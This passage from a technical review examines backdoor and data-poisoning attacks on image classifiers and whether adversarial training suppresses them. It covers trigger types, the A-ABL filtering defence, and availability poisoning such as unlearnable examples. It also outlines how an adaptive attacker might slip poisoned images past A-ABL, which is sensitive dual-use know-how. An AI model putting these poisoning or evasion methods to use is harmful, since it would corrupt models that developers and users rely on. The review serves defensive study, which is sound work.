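The tenfold difference in the amount of poisoned data is the most obvious possible explanation. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Weng and colleagues found that halving the amount of poisoned data lowered attack success only slightly, to 95.4%. Attack success might fall much faster at a larger perturbation budget.

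A simplified calculation shows how dose and budget could interact. Once a network has begun to associate the trigger with birds, PGD can raise the loss on pictures of other classes by drawing a faint copy of the trigger on them. Training on these pictures with their correct labels weakens the association, while training on the poisoned birds strengthens it. Suppose the budget lets PGD add or remove a share τ of the trigger. In the model from the previous section, where v is the weight the network gives the trigger, the total push on v over one pass through the data is

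$$n_p\,(1-p)(1-\tau) \;-\; n_o\, q\, \tau$$

There are n_p poisoned images, and p is the average probability that the network assigns them their correct label under attack. There are n_o images of other classes (45,000 for CIFAR-10), and q is the average probability that it assigns them the target label under attack. This example uses p = 0.5 and q = 0.06, with τ = 0.03 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.06 at 16/255.

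| Poisoned images | Budget | Push from poisoned images | Push from other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8/255 | +121 | −81 | +40 |
| 250 | 16/255 | +118 | −162 | −44 |
| 2,500 | 16/255 | +1,175 | −162 | +1,013 |

With 250 poisoned images, doubling the budget makes training discourage the backdoor instead of encouraging it. With 2,500, training still strongly encourages the backdoor even after the budget is doubled. These probabilities are invented, and a real network might learn to respond only to a full-strength trigger, in which case the faint copies would have no effect. Neither study tested this explanation.

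The number of poisoned images cannot be the whole explanation, because under ordinary training the network of Gao and colleagues learned the trigger perfectly from 250 images, while that of Weng and colleagues learned it less well from 2,500. Something else must have made the trigger much easier to learn in Gao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps the network, the exact pattern or the training schedule. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also reports a large difference between attacks at the same poisoning rate. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, one clean-label attack succeeded 48.18% of the time and another 1.78%, so the experiments there poison half of the class instead.

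The number of PGD steps and the width of the network seem less likely to explain the different results. At 8/255, Weng and colleagues got nearly the same attack success with five PGD steps as with ten, and doubling the number of filters in each layer also made little difference. Those checks do not rule out an effect at 16/255, and ResNet-18 differs from their network in more than width.

The near-zero success rate could also mean that the network had largely stopped predicting "bird", which would make any attack on that class fail. Even without a backdoor, a network with 70% clean accuracy would label about 3% of images from other classes as birds if its mistakes were spread evenly, so a rate close to zero is lower than ordinary mistakes would produce.

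To resolve the conflict, one team would need to train both networks at both doses, using the same trigger and PGD settings, with budgets of 0, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and several random seeds. The most informative case is ResNet-18 at 16/255 with 5% of the training set poisoned. If the backdoor returned, dose would explain most of the conflict. If it did not, the cause would more likely be the network or the way it was trained. The team should also report how many clean images of the target class each network recognises.

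The papers conflict less than their general conclusions suggest. The meta-review of Weng and colleagues' paper restated their finding to say that robust models tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with an image's class. That can be true even if spatial training removes patch triggers and L-infinity training removes a dirty-label blended trigger.

### Room for a backdoor

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum study what makes a backdoor possible. Their theory covers two-class problems with dirty-label poison and assumes a learner that picks a classifier with as few training errors as possible. A backdoored classifier has to treat genuine and triggered inputs differently, so the model must be flexible enough to fit both.

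They call this flexibility memorization capacity. Let h* be the true classifier, and let X₁, …, X_k be sets of inputs that do not overlap. A family of models can memorize these sets if, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, it contains a classifier h such that

$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

𝒟 is the distribution of genuine inputs. The memorization capacity is the largest number of sets that the family can memorize in this way.

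For example, suppose each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in genuine images. The true class is the sign of x₁, which lies between −1 and 1. The linear classifiers sign(x₁ + 5x₂) and sign(x₁ − 5x₂) are both correct on every genuine image, but whenever x₂ = 1, the first outputs +1 and the second outputs −1. Linear classifiers can therefore memorize the set of images in which x₂ = 1, and an attacker can use that pixel as a trigger. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues placed in the dark corner of MNIST digits worked in much the same way.

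If genuine images filled the whole space of possible inputs, changing the weights of such a classifier could reduce its accuracy on some of them. Manoj and Blum give such an example with linear classifiers through the origin, where the memorization capacity is zero.

They prove that a backdoor meeting their definition of success exists if and only if the models can memorize at least one set of triggered inputs. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the models and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean examples, so a tiny share of a very large dataset can be enough. In ordinary training, no clean image contains the trigger, so adding clean images doesn't counteract it. Adversarial training could counteract it by adding the trigger, or part of it, to clean images.

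### High robust loss as a warning

Manoj and Blum use this idea to detect poison. They define the robust loss of a classifier h on a training set S as the share of examples that some allowed alteration makes it misclassify:

$$\mathcal{L}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\text{patch}}\ \mathbb{1}\big[h(\text{patch}(x)) \ne y\big]$$

Suppose an attacker stamps an X on pictures of fours and labels them "zero". If the perturbation budget in training is large enough to produce that X, robust training must also account for genuine fours with an X added, which are still labeled "four". No classifier can fit both labels on nearly identical pictures. When most fours are genuine, predicting "four" for both gives the lowest loss. The poisoned images then count as errors because they are labeled "zero", so the robust training loss rises by roughly the share of poisoned images.

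With enough data, a low robust loss on the training set implies a low robust loss on new images, including those with the trigger. If the training loss is high, the developer should inspect the data before using the model.

Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST with an X in the top left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3. They trained a small convolutional network for two epochs, using 40-step PGD with the same 0.3 budget. The table shows the results for the target label "zero".

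| Share of the training set poisoned | 0% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success, PGD training | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Robust training loss, PGD training | 9% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 41% |
| Error on unattacked training images, PGD training | 2% | 7% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Error on clean test images, PGD training | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

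The attack always succeeded on ordinary networks, whose training error stayed at 1% and did not reveal the poisoning. It almost never succeeded after PGD training. Results were similar for the other nine target digits. The highest success rate after PGD training was 6%, for the digit nine at a 30% poisoning rate.

In every column, the error on unattacked training images is close to 2% plus the poisoning rate. The network evidently learned the genuine digits and did not fit most of the poisoned labels, as the argument predicts. But it trained for only two epochs, and with longer training a network might begin to memorize the wrong labels.

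The argument fails if the trigger lies outside the training budget. In the MNIST experiments of Soremekun and colleagues, dirty-label squares still succeeded 100% of the time after adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is too small to turn even one black pixel white. Clean-label poison need not raise the robust loss either, because a correctly labelled zero with an X on it does not contradict any other training image.

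Low poisoning rates are also hard to detect. At a rate of 0.5%, the robust training loss would rise by about half a percentage point. Manoj and Blum estimated this loss from a sample of 5,000 images, and such an estimate can be off by up to about 2 points. A developer also needs to know what the loss would have been on clean data, which is much less predictable for datasets harder than MNIST.

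## Which backdoor triggers survive adversarial training, and why?

Under standard PGD training, triggers that strongly change a few pixels usually survive, and faint triggers spread over the whole image usually fail. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10. Four kept success rates of at least 99.8%, while the other three fell to between 3.4% and 7.6%. Most of this difference depends on how much the trigger changes each pixel relative to the perturbation budget used in training. They also built a defence on this difference, which lowered the average success rate of the seven attacks to 3.00%, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

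### Seven triggers under the same training

Zhao and Wressnegger trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, using ten-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used seven published attacks:

- BadNets stamps one small, fixed patch on every poisoned image, such as a white 3 × 3 square in a corner.
- Trojan stamps a fixed patch designed to activate particular neurons.
- CLB is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, which combines a patch with a PGD perturbation that obscures the image's real content.
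- IAB draws a different pattern for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate the patterns, and a mask limits where they appear.
- Blend mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image, here at an opacity of 0.1.
- SSBA hides a short text string in each image as faint noise, which also differs from image to image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, used an encoder network to produce it.
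- WaNet bends the image slightly with one fixed, smooth warp.

CLB poisoned half of the target class, which is 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The other attacks used dirty labels and poisoned 10% of the set. Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the experiment on GTSRB, which has about 39,000 photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where they used a larger network and replaced the Hello Kitty trigger with random noise. The table gives the attack success rates after adversarial training.

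| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.87% |
| Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99.03% |
| CLB | 99.97% | 69.59% | 97.68% |
| IAB | 99.83% | 100% | 99.87% |
| Blend | 3.37% | 13.73% | 3.26% |
| SSBA | 7.57% | 2.11% | 3.47% |
| WaNet | 3.61% | 2.01% | 4.32% |

The usual tests of clean and robust accuracy would not have revealed the surviving backdoors. The CIFAR-10 network poisoned with BadNets had 83.72% clean and 46.28% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than those of the network trained on clean data. The low attack success rates for Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10 are close to the roughly 2% that ordinary mistakes would produce.

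Two GTSRB results fit the pattern less well. Blend's 13.73% success rate is far above the roughly 0.3% that evenly spread errors would give, so a weak backdoor remained. CLB succeeded on only 69.59% of triggered images after the attacker poisoned half of the target class, which is about 1.2% of the training set for a class of average size. On Tiny-ImageNet, CLB succeeded 97.68% of the time, even though only about 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. There the attacker poisoned every image in the target class, so the network never saw the class without the trigger. The share of the class that is poisoned may therefore matter more than the share of the whole training set.

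Zhao and Wressnegger also varied the poisoning rate and the perturbation budget used in training for BadNets, Trojan, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10. Blend and WaNet began to weaken at a budget of 2/255, and training at 8/255 suppressed them. The patch attacks, BadNets and Trojan, survived at 8/255. Adversarial training was more effective at lower poisoning rates, and at low enough rates it suppressed even the patch attacks. That rate must differ between patches, because Gao and colleagues' clean-label checkerboard survived training at 12/255 with only 0.5% of the training set poisoned.

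### Trigger size and the training budget

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to between 0 and 1. The table compares the largest change that each of two triggers can make.

| | 3 × 3 patch | Blend, opacity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers changed | 27 | 3,072 |
| Largest change to one number (L-infinity) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Largest total change (L2) | √27 × 1.0 = 5.2 | √3,072 × 0.1 = 5.5 |
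| Share of the largest change that a budget of 8/255 can cancel | 3% | 31% |

The patch and the blended picture are almost the same size in L2 norm. But PGD with an L-infinity limit can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, and it can't change the patch more by changing the rest of the image less. It can therefore turn a white pixel in the patch only very slightly grey, while it can counter a blended picture by changing all 3,072 values in the image.

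PGD can remove more than 31% of a blended trigger, because most of the changes are smaller than 0.1. Blending changes a pixel of value x by α(t − x), where t is the trigger's value and α its opacity. If the pixel values in the image and the trigger were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average change would be 0.033, about the same as the training budget. PGD could then erase the trigger from about half of the pixel values and remove about two thirds of the total change.

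Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiment is consistent with this calculation. Their training budget was as large as the biggest change their X trigger made to any pixel, so PGD could erase the trigger entirely, and the backdoor almost never worked.

### What PGD does to a poisoned image

For a poisoned image x̂ with the attacker's label y_t, the inner maximization is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ \hat{x}+\delta,\ y_t)$$

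Suppose x̂ is an image of a frog with a trigger and the label "bird". PGD raises the loss by making the network less likely to predict "bird", which it can do by fading the trigger and strengthening the features that identify a frog. On an unpoisoned image of a frog, PGD can add a faint copy of the trigger, as described in the previous section. To fit all its training data, the network must classify the frog with the faded trigger as a bird and the frog with the faint copy as a frog.

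We can use the simplified model from the earlier sections to see when one network can do both. The network's score is s = u + vt, and it classifies the image as a bird if s is positive. Here u = −3 is the contribution of the frog's own features, t is the visibility of the trigger, and v is the weight the network gives the trigger. An attack at 8/255 can shift u by 2 in either direction, and an attack with a smaller budget shifts it proportionally less. The attack can also remove or add a share τ of the trigger. For the blended trigger, τ comes from the calculation with evenly spread pixel values. The other figures are invented.

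| Trigger and training budget | τ | v needed for poisoned frogs | v allowed by clean frogs | Can the network fit both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 8/255 | 0.03 | Above 5.2 | Below 33 | Yes |
| Blend, 2/255 | 0.22 | Above 4.5 | Below 11 | Yes |
| Blend, 4/255 | 0.40 | Above 6.7 | Below 5.0 | No |
| Blend, 8/255 | 0.68 | Above 16 | Below 1.5 | No |

In the first row, for instance, the attacked poisoned frog scores −3 − 2 + 0.97v, which is positive if v is above 5.2. The attacked clean frog scores −3 + 2 + 0.03v, which is negative if v is below 33. Any weight v between 5.2 and 33 fits both images, so the network can learn the backdoor without any training errors.

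For the blended trigger at 8/255, no weight fits both the clean and the poisoned images. The network has to misclassify one group, and when 10% of the training set is poisoned, misclassifying the poisoned images adds less to the loss. Zhao and Wressnegger saw a similar pattern when they adversarially trained a network on data containing Blend images. The loss on clean images fell during training, both with and without an attack, while the loss on poisoned images stayed high.

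A real network might respond only to a strong trigger. It could then distinguish poisoned frogs from clean ones under a 4/255 attack, which leaves at least 60% of the trigger on a poisoned frog and adds at most 40% of it to a clean one. It could not do this at 8/255, because an attacked clean frog can show more of the trigger than an attacked poisoned one.

PGD may even strengthen a patch backdoor. Without an attack, the network classifies the poisoned frog as a "bird" if the patch's weight is just above 3. Under attack, the weight has to exceed 5.2, because PGD strengthens the frog features that the patch must outweigh. Zhao and Wressnegger similarly found that adversarial training could make patch-poisoned images more resistant to perturbation than ordinary training did.

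### Triggers that size does not explain

WaNet warps images instead of adding a pattern that PGD could cancel. Nguyen and Tran choose random displacements at a 4 × 4 grid of points, interpolate smoothly between them, and move the pixels of every poisoned image accordingly. This changes a patch of plain sky very little, but moving a sharp black-and-white edge by half a pixel can change a pixel value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is sixteen times the training budget. Adversarial training suppressed the backdoor on all three datasets, although the size of the changes alone would suggest that it should survive in images with many sharp edges.

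This may be because networks do not rely on the large changes. Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn small pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and a small perturbation could easily overwrite those. To make the network learn the warp, they added correctly labelled images with a randomly disturbed version of it, using twice as many of these as poisoned images. The added images might also make the backdoor more fragile, because they train the network to ignore distortions very similar to the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test WaNet without these images.

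How strongly a trigger changes the image seems to matter more than whether it looks the same in every image. IAB and SSBA both vary their triggers from image to image, but IAB survived adversarial training and SSBA did not. IAB replaces pixel values inside its mask, whereas Li and colleagues trained SSBA's encoder to keep the altered image looking like the original. IAB's survival is also evidence against Weng and colleagues' suggestion that robust networks rely on a patch partly because it looks the same in every poisoned image. Nguyen and Tran designed IAB so that a pattern made for one image does not work on another, and when they put mismatched patterns on CIFAR-10 images, the network still classified 88.16% of them correctly.

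A faint trigger can still survive adversarial training if it resembles something that a robust network uses anyway. For example, adversarial training did not weaken the Grond attack, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation, and it more than doubled the success of Soremekun and colleagues' faint adversarial trigger on MNIST. Trigger size therefore predicts survival well among the seven attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger chose, but it may not for other attacks.

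### A defence in three stages

Zhao and Wressnegger call their defence A-ABL, for adversarially robust anti-backdoor learning. It removes the poison that adversarial training cannot suppress and leaves the rest to adversarial training. It needs no clean images.

1. The developer trains a network on all the data in the ordinary way for 20 epochs. The network learns the backdoor along with the real classes.
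2. The developer attacks every training image with five gradient steps and a budget of only 2/255 (1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet), then removes the images whose labels resist the attack.
3. The developer trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images, using ten-step PGD at 8/255 for 100 epochs.

The second stage works because an ordinary network is easy to fool on clean images but not on images with a strong patch, which still makes it predict the target label. Anti-backdoor learning, one of the defences that Gao and colleagues tested, instead looks for images with an unusually low loss early in ordinary training. In Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison, BadNets images stood out by their low loss at a poisoning rate of 10% but not at 1%. After a small attack on the images, the poisoned ones stood out at both rates.

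The boundary between resistant and vulnerable images adapts to the data. Zhao and Wressnegger use a version of the loss that is especially high for misclassified images, which separates the losses into two clusters, and place the threshold by Otsu's method. It chooses the threshold that maximizes

$$w_0\,w_1\,(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2$$

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of images below and above the threshold, and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average losses. For six images with losses of 1, 1, 9, 10, 10 and 11, a threshold between 1 and 9 gives (1/3)(2/3)(10 − 1)² = 18. One between 9 and 10 gives only about 11, so the method removes the two images with a loss of 1.

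The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The numbers of remaining poisoned images follow from the poisoning rates that Zhao and Wressnegger report. The attacker started with 2,500 poisoned images for CLB and 5,000 for the other attacks.

| Attack | Share of all images kept | Poisoned images left | Success after ordinary training on the rest | Success after adversarial training on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
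| BadNets | 82% | About 50 | 4.53% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | 77% | About 20 | 1.56% | 1.44% |
| CLB | 85% | About 0 | 0.63% | 0.59% |
| IAB | 83% | About 130 | 99.93% | 6.88% |
| Blend | 90% | About 4,500 | 99.95% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | 90% | About 4,700 | 100% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | 86% | About 5,000 | 98.60% | 3.31% |

The filter removed nearly all the poisoned images in the first four attacks. Against Blend it did no better than random removal, and against WaNet almost all the images it removed were clean. Adversarial training still suppressed both the Blend and WaNet backdoors.

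With IAB, about 130 poisoned images were enough for a nearly perfect backdoor under ordinary training, but adversarial training on the same images held the attack's success rate to 6.88%. With all 5,000 poisoned images, adversarial training at the same budget left the success rate at 99.83%. This supports the idea from the previous section that the amount of poisoned data can determine whether adversarial training keeps or suppresses a backdoor. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of amount, because the 130 images were the ones that failed to resist a small attack and may have contained weaker triggers.

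The filter also discards many clean images, but this has little effect on accuracy. On unpoisoned GTSRB data it removed about half of the training set, and clean accuracy after adversarial training fell from 89.27% to 87.43%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data it removed 10%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

### Results and costs of the defence

Zhao and Wressnegger compared A-ABL with adversarial training alone and with four defences that aim only to prevent backdoors: anti-backdoor learning (ABL), DBD, D-ST and CBD. DBD first learns image features without using the labels. D-ST separates images by how much their features change under random transformations. CBD trains one network to capture the backdoor, then trains a second to share as little information as possible with the first. The table gives averages over the seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

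| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 88.49% | Not measured | 11.23% | 55.81% |
| DBD | 90.09% | Not measured | 61.09% | 99.99% |
| D-ST | 91.43% | Not measured | 25.42% | 99.72% |
| CBD | 90.09% | Not measured | 16.41% | 69.10% |
| Adversarial training | 83.42% | 46.65% | 59.19% | 100% |
| A-ABL | 82.90% | 47.15% | 3.00% | 6.88% |

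A-ABL was the only defence that worked against all seven attacks, but its clean accuracy was 6 to 9 points below that of the backdoor-only defences. Nearly all of this loss comes from adversarial training, which had about the same clean accuracy without the filter. A developer who also needs robustness to PGD would have to accept such a loss anyway, and could use A-ABL to add protection against backdoors with almost no further loss of accuracy.

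It need not require more computation either. With ten-step PGD, one epoch of adversarial training takes about as much computation as eleven ordinary epochs. Removing 10% of the images therefore saves about 110 ordinary epochs' worth of computation over the whole run, which is more than the first two stages require. Composite adversarial training, by contrast, must compute two kinds of perturbation for every image.

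The case for A-ABL is weaker if backdoors are the only concern. On Tiny-ImageNet, CBD held average attack success to 2.87% with 50.36% clean accuracy, while A-ABL reached 1.83% with 41.72%. A later defence also does better on CIFAR-10. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 90% clean accuracy and less than 2% attack success against three attacks, including a clean-label one, and 90% clean accuracy and 2% attack success against WaNet.

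Guo and colleagues' method checks each image's label against the average features of about ten images per class that the developer has verified as clean. It also makes the network unlearn images whose features are far from those of the verified ones. A-ABL does not require these verified images. Guo and colleagues left perturbation-based training out of their comparison because they regard it as useful only against weak triggers. That is fair for adversarial training alone, but A-ABL also has a filter that is meant to remove strong triggers. They did not measure robust accuracy, so their results do not show which method suits a developer who expects both backdoors and adversarial perturbations.

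A-ABL also worked on three other network architectures, where no attack succeeded more than 7.73% of the time. It remained effective at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. At 20%, WaNet succeeded 14.28% of the time, and clean accuracy in that test fell to 72.17%. The lower accuracy is hardly surprising, because WaNet also distorts additional images, so the attacker had altered 60% of the training set.

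### Stronger tests of the defence

Zhao and Wressnegger measured robust accuracy with ten PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the same settings they used in training. They didn't report results for AutoAttack, which usually gives scores a few points lower for networks of this kind. A-ABL's half-point advantage over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much, especially since it was 1.7 points behind on GTSRB. A-ABL's last stage is ordinary PGD training, so there is no particular reason to suspect that the robustness is false, but the true robust accuracy is probably below the reported 47.15%.

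A more serious gap is that A-ABL has not been tested against an attack designed to get past it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes A-ABL as producing models that are both backdoor-free and adversarially robust, but tests on seven attacks that predate the defence cannot establish that. An attacker who knew about A-ABL would want poisoned images that pass the filter because a small adversarial perturbation changes an ordinary network's prediction on them. The images would also need a trigger too strong for PGD to erase in the final stage.

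One way to attempt this is to add cover images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, weakening the link between the trigger and the target class. In Guo and colleagues' tests at a 5% poisoning rate, anti-backdoor learning found 95% of the images poisoned with an ordinary patch but none of those from a blended attack with cover images. Combining cover images with a patch might similarly make the poisoned images less resistant to A-ABL's small attack, but it might also weaken the backdoor too much for it to survive adversarial training.

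The attacker could also use a weaker patch in training than at test time. Turner and colleagues reduced the strength of their patch from 255 to as little as 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and found that networks could still learn a less visible trigger. At a strength of 64, PGD with a budget of 8 could cancel only an eighth of the patch's strength, and the attacker could still use the full-strength patch at test time. It is not known whether images with the weaker patch would pass the filter. Gao and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at plain L-infinity training, which has no filter, so their results don't settle this.

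Testing only the original trigger may also miss a backdoor that remains. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) presents an attack that searches backdoored networks for alternative triggers, and reports that these can still work after defences are applied. It used networks backdoored with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAB, at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%. A-ABL tries to stop a backdoor from forming in the final network, so it may leave fewer alternative triggers than repairing the network after training would. Checking this would require searching for new triggers in networks trained with A-ABL, as well as testing the original ones.

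## Does adversarial training protect against poisoning that uses no trigger?

Adversarial training protects well against most poison meant to make a classifier useless. On CIFAR-10, six such attacks left ordinary networks with 9% to 61% accuracy, while adversarially trained networks reached 83% to 87%, about the same as when trained on clean data. This protection is most reliable when the perturbations allowed in training are at least as large as the changes to the poisoned images. Even then, some newer poison limits accuracy to about 71%, and another kind leaves clean accuracy high but removes much of the network's robustness to PGD. PGD training can also stop poison aimed at a single test image, but in one comparison, training on simulated poison protected about as well and kept clean accuracy 11 percentage points higher.

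### Ruining a model or one of its answers

Availability attacks lower a model's overall accuracy on test images. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a specific test image in advance and makes the model misclassify it. Neither attack alters anything at test time, and all the attacks in this section leave the training images correctly labeled.

Someone may poison data for a good reason. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a social media company could slightly alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that nobody could train a useful model on scraped copies. Images protected this way are often called unlearnable examples. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists several other names for the same idea, including delusive attacks and generalization attacks.

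Availability attacks on neural networks usually alter the whole training set, whereas a targeted attack may need to alter only 1% of it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that a developer can measure the general loss of accuracy from an availability attack before using the model, and adjust the training to reduce it. A targeted attack is harder to notice, because a model that misclassifies one chosen image looks normal in every ordinary test.

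### How faint changes ruin a training set

One of the simplest availability attacks adds a fixed random pattern to every training image of a class, with a different pattern for each class. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tried this on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 10.12% of clean test images correctly, no better than guessing. The network had apparently learned the ten patterns, which clean test images lack, instead of the objects, much as it might learn ten backdoor triggers.

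*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang et al., 2021) computes perturbations that lower the training loss, instead of drawing them at random, so the network learns little from the rest of the image. In a comparison by Fowl et al., this method reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 19.85%.

Fowl and colleagues instead raise the loss. They run PGD against a network trained on clean data and keep the altered images with their original labels. A picture of a dog might then contain non-robust features of a cat but still have the label "dog". A new network trained on these images learns to associate those features with dogs, so it tends to classify real cats as dogs. Its accuracy was 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.52%. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each poisoned image with the class that the first network predicted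 for it, the images became useful for training again.

Adversarial training also uses PGD-altered images with correct labels, yet it produces a working classifier because it recomputes the perturbations whenever the network changes. If the network begins to rely on a pattern, PGD attacks that pattern next. A poisoner computes each perturbation only once, so the new network can learn it as a fixed part of the image.

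The attack also works on large datasets such as ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45% by pushing all images of a class towards the same wrong class. But the attacker needs to poison most of the data. When only part of a training set was poisoned, networks did about as well as if they had been trained without the poisoned images. Partial poisoning can still protect individuals. In a face-recognition test, poisoning only some people's pictures reduced accuracy on those people from 86% to 8%.

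### Why training against perturbations limits the damage

Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training on poisoned images minimises an upper limit on the loss on the original ones. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of original images and 𝒟̂ the poisoned version, in which every image has moved by at most ε and kept its label. For any parameters θ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\hat{x}+\delta,y)\Big]$$

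If the poisoner moved an image by at most ε, the original is within ε of the poisoned copy. The inner maximization covers every image within ε of that copy, including the original, so the original's loss cannot exceed the maximum.

The training budget must therefore be at least as large as the poison's, in the same norm. If it is smaller, the original image may lie outside the region that training covers, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it is larger, the guarantee holds but the guaranteed limit is looser. The theorem also doesn't cover poison that exceeds the norm limit. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, designed an availability attack against adversarial training that attaches tiny stickers to the training images. A sticker can change a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

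Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255 for both the poison and the training. They call perturbations that lower the loss "hypocritical". The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Generated by an autoencoder | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
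| Adversarial | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Hypocritical | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| Adversarial, one pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| Hypocritical, one pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

PGD training on the poisoned data brought accuracy to within 2.4 points of what PGD training reaches on clean data. Random noise helped much less, so the direction of the perturbations matters here, as it did for backdoors. The adversarially trained networks were still 8 to 12 points less accurate than an ordinary network trained on clean images, largely because adversarial training itself lowers accuracy.

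The results are much better than the theorem guarantees. In terms of errors rather than loss, the theorem means that the error rate on original images is at most the error rate on poisoned images under attack. A network that misclassifies half of the poisoned images under attack is therefore only guaranteed 50% clean accuracy. The theorem also applies to whole distributions, while a developer has a limited number of training images, and robustness on those may not carry over to new ones. Poison that made robust learning harder could still do considerable damage without contradicting the theorem.

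A training budget somewhat below the poison's can be enough. With an L2 poison budget of 0.5, Tao and colleagues found that training budgets of about 0.1 to 0.4 worked best, depending on the attack. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned at 8/255, without data augmentation. Against one error-minimizing poison, accuracy was 10% with a training budget of 2/255, 70% at 4/255 and 77% at 6/255. It then fell to 72% at 8/255 and 62% at 16/255. Budgets larger than needed to disrupt the poison only increased the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

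### Poison that aims at robust accuracy

In the table, the network PGD-trained on hypocritical poison was more accurate on clean images than the one PGD-trained on clean data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) returned to this kind of poison in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* and measured robust accuracy as well. They found that it can make adversarial training produce a network that depends on non-robust features. They call poison with this aim a stability attack.

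Their explanation adapts the two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The d weak features still have mean ηy, but the strong feature is now also normally distributed, with mean y, and every feature has standard deviation σ. An ordinary linear classifier weights the features in proportion to their means, while a robust one uses only the strong feature.

Suppose η = 0.1, d = 300, σ = 0.25 and the test-time attack has an L-infinity budget of 0.2. As in the earlier example, both classifiers do well on clean inputs, but the attack makes the ordinary one misclassify nearly every input. The robust one is still about 99.9% accurate under the attack.

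When a linear classifier is adversarially trained on this problem, the attack pulls the mean of every feature towards zero by the size of the training budget. The classifier gives no weight to features whose means reach zero, and weights the others in proportion to what remains of their means. The table applies this to training data with and without poison. The poisoner can also move each feature by 0.2, and all means are multiplied by the label.

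| Training data | Training budget | Mean of strong feature, before and after attack | Mean of each weak feature, before and after attack | Classifier learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0 | Robust |
| Adversarial poison | 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.6 | −0.1 → 0 | Robust |
| Hypocritical poison | 0.2 | 1.2 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 0.1 | Ordinary |
| Hypocritical poison | 0.3 | 1.2 → 0.9 | 0.3 → 0 | Robust |

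The third row shows why the usual budget fails. Hypocritical poison strengthens every feature by 0.2, and the training attack weakens every feature by 0.2, so the two cancel. The features then have the same means as in the original data, and training produces the ordinary classifier, which has excellent clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

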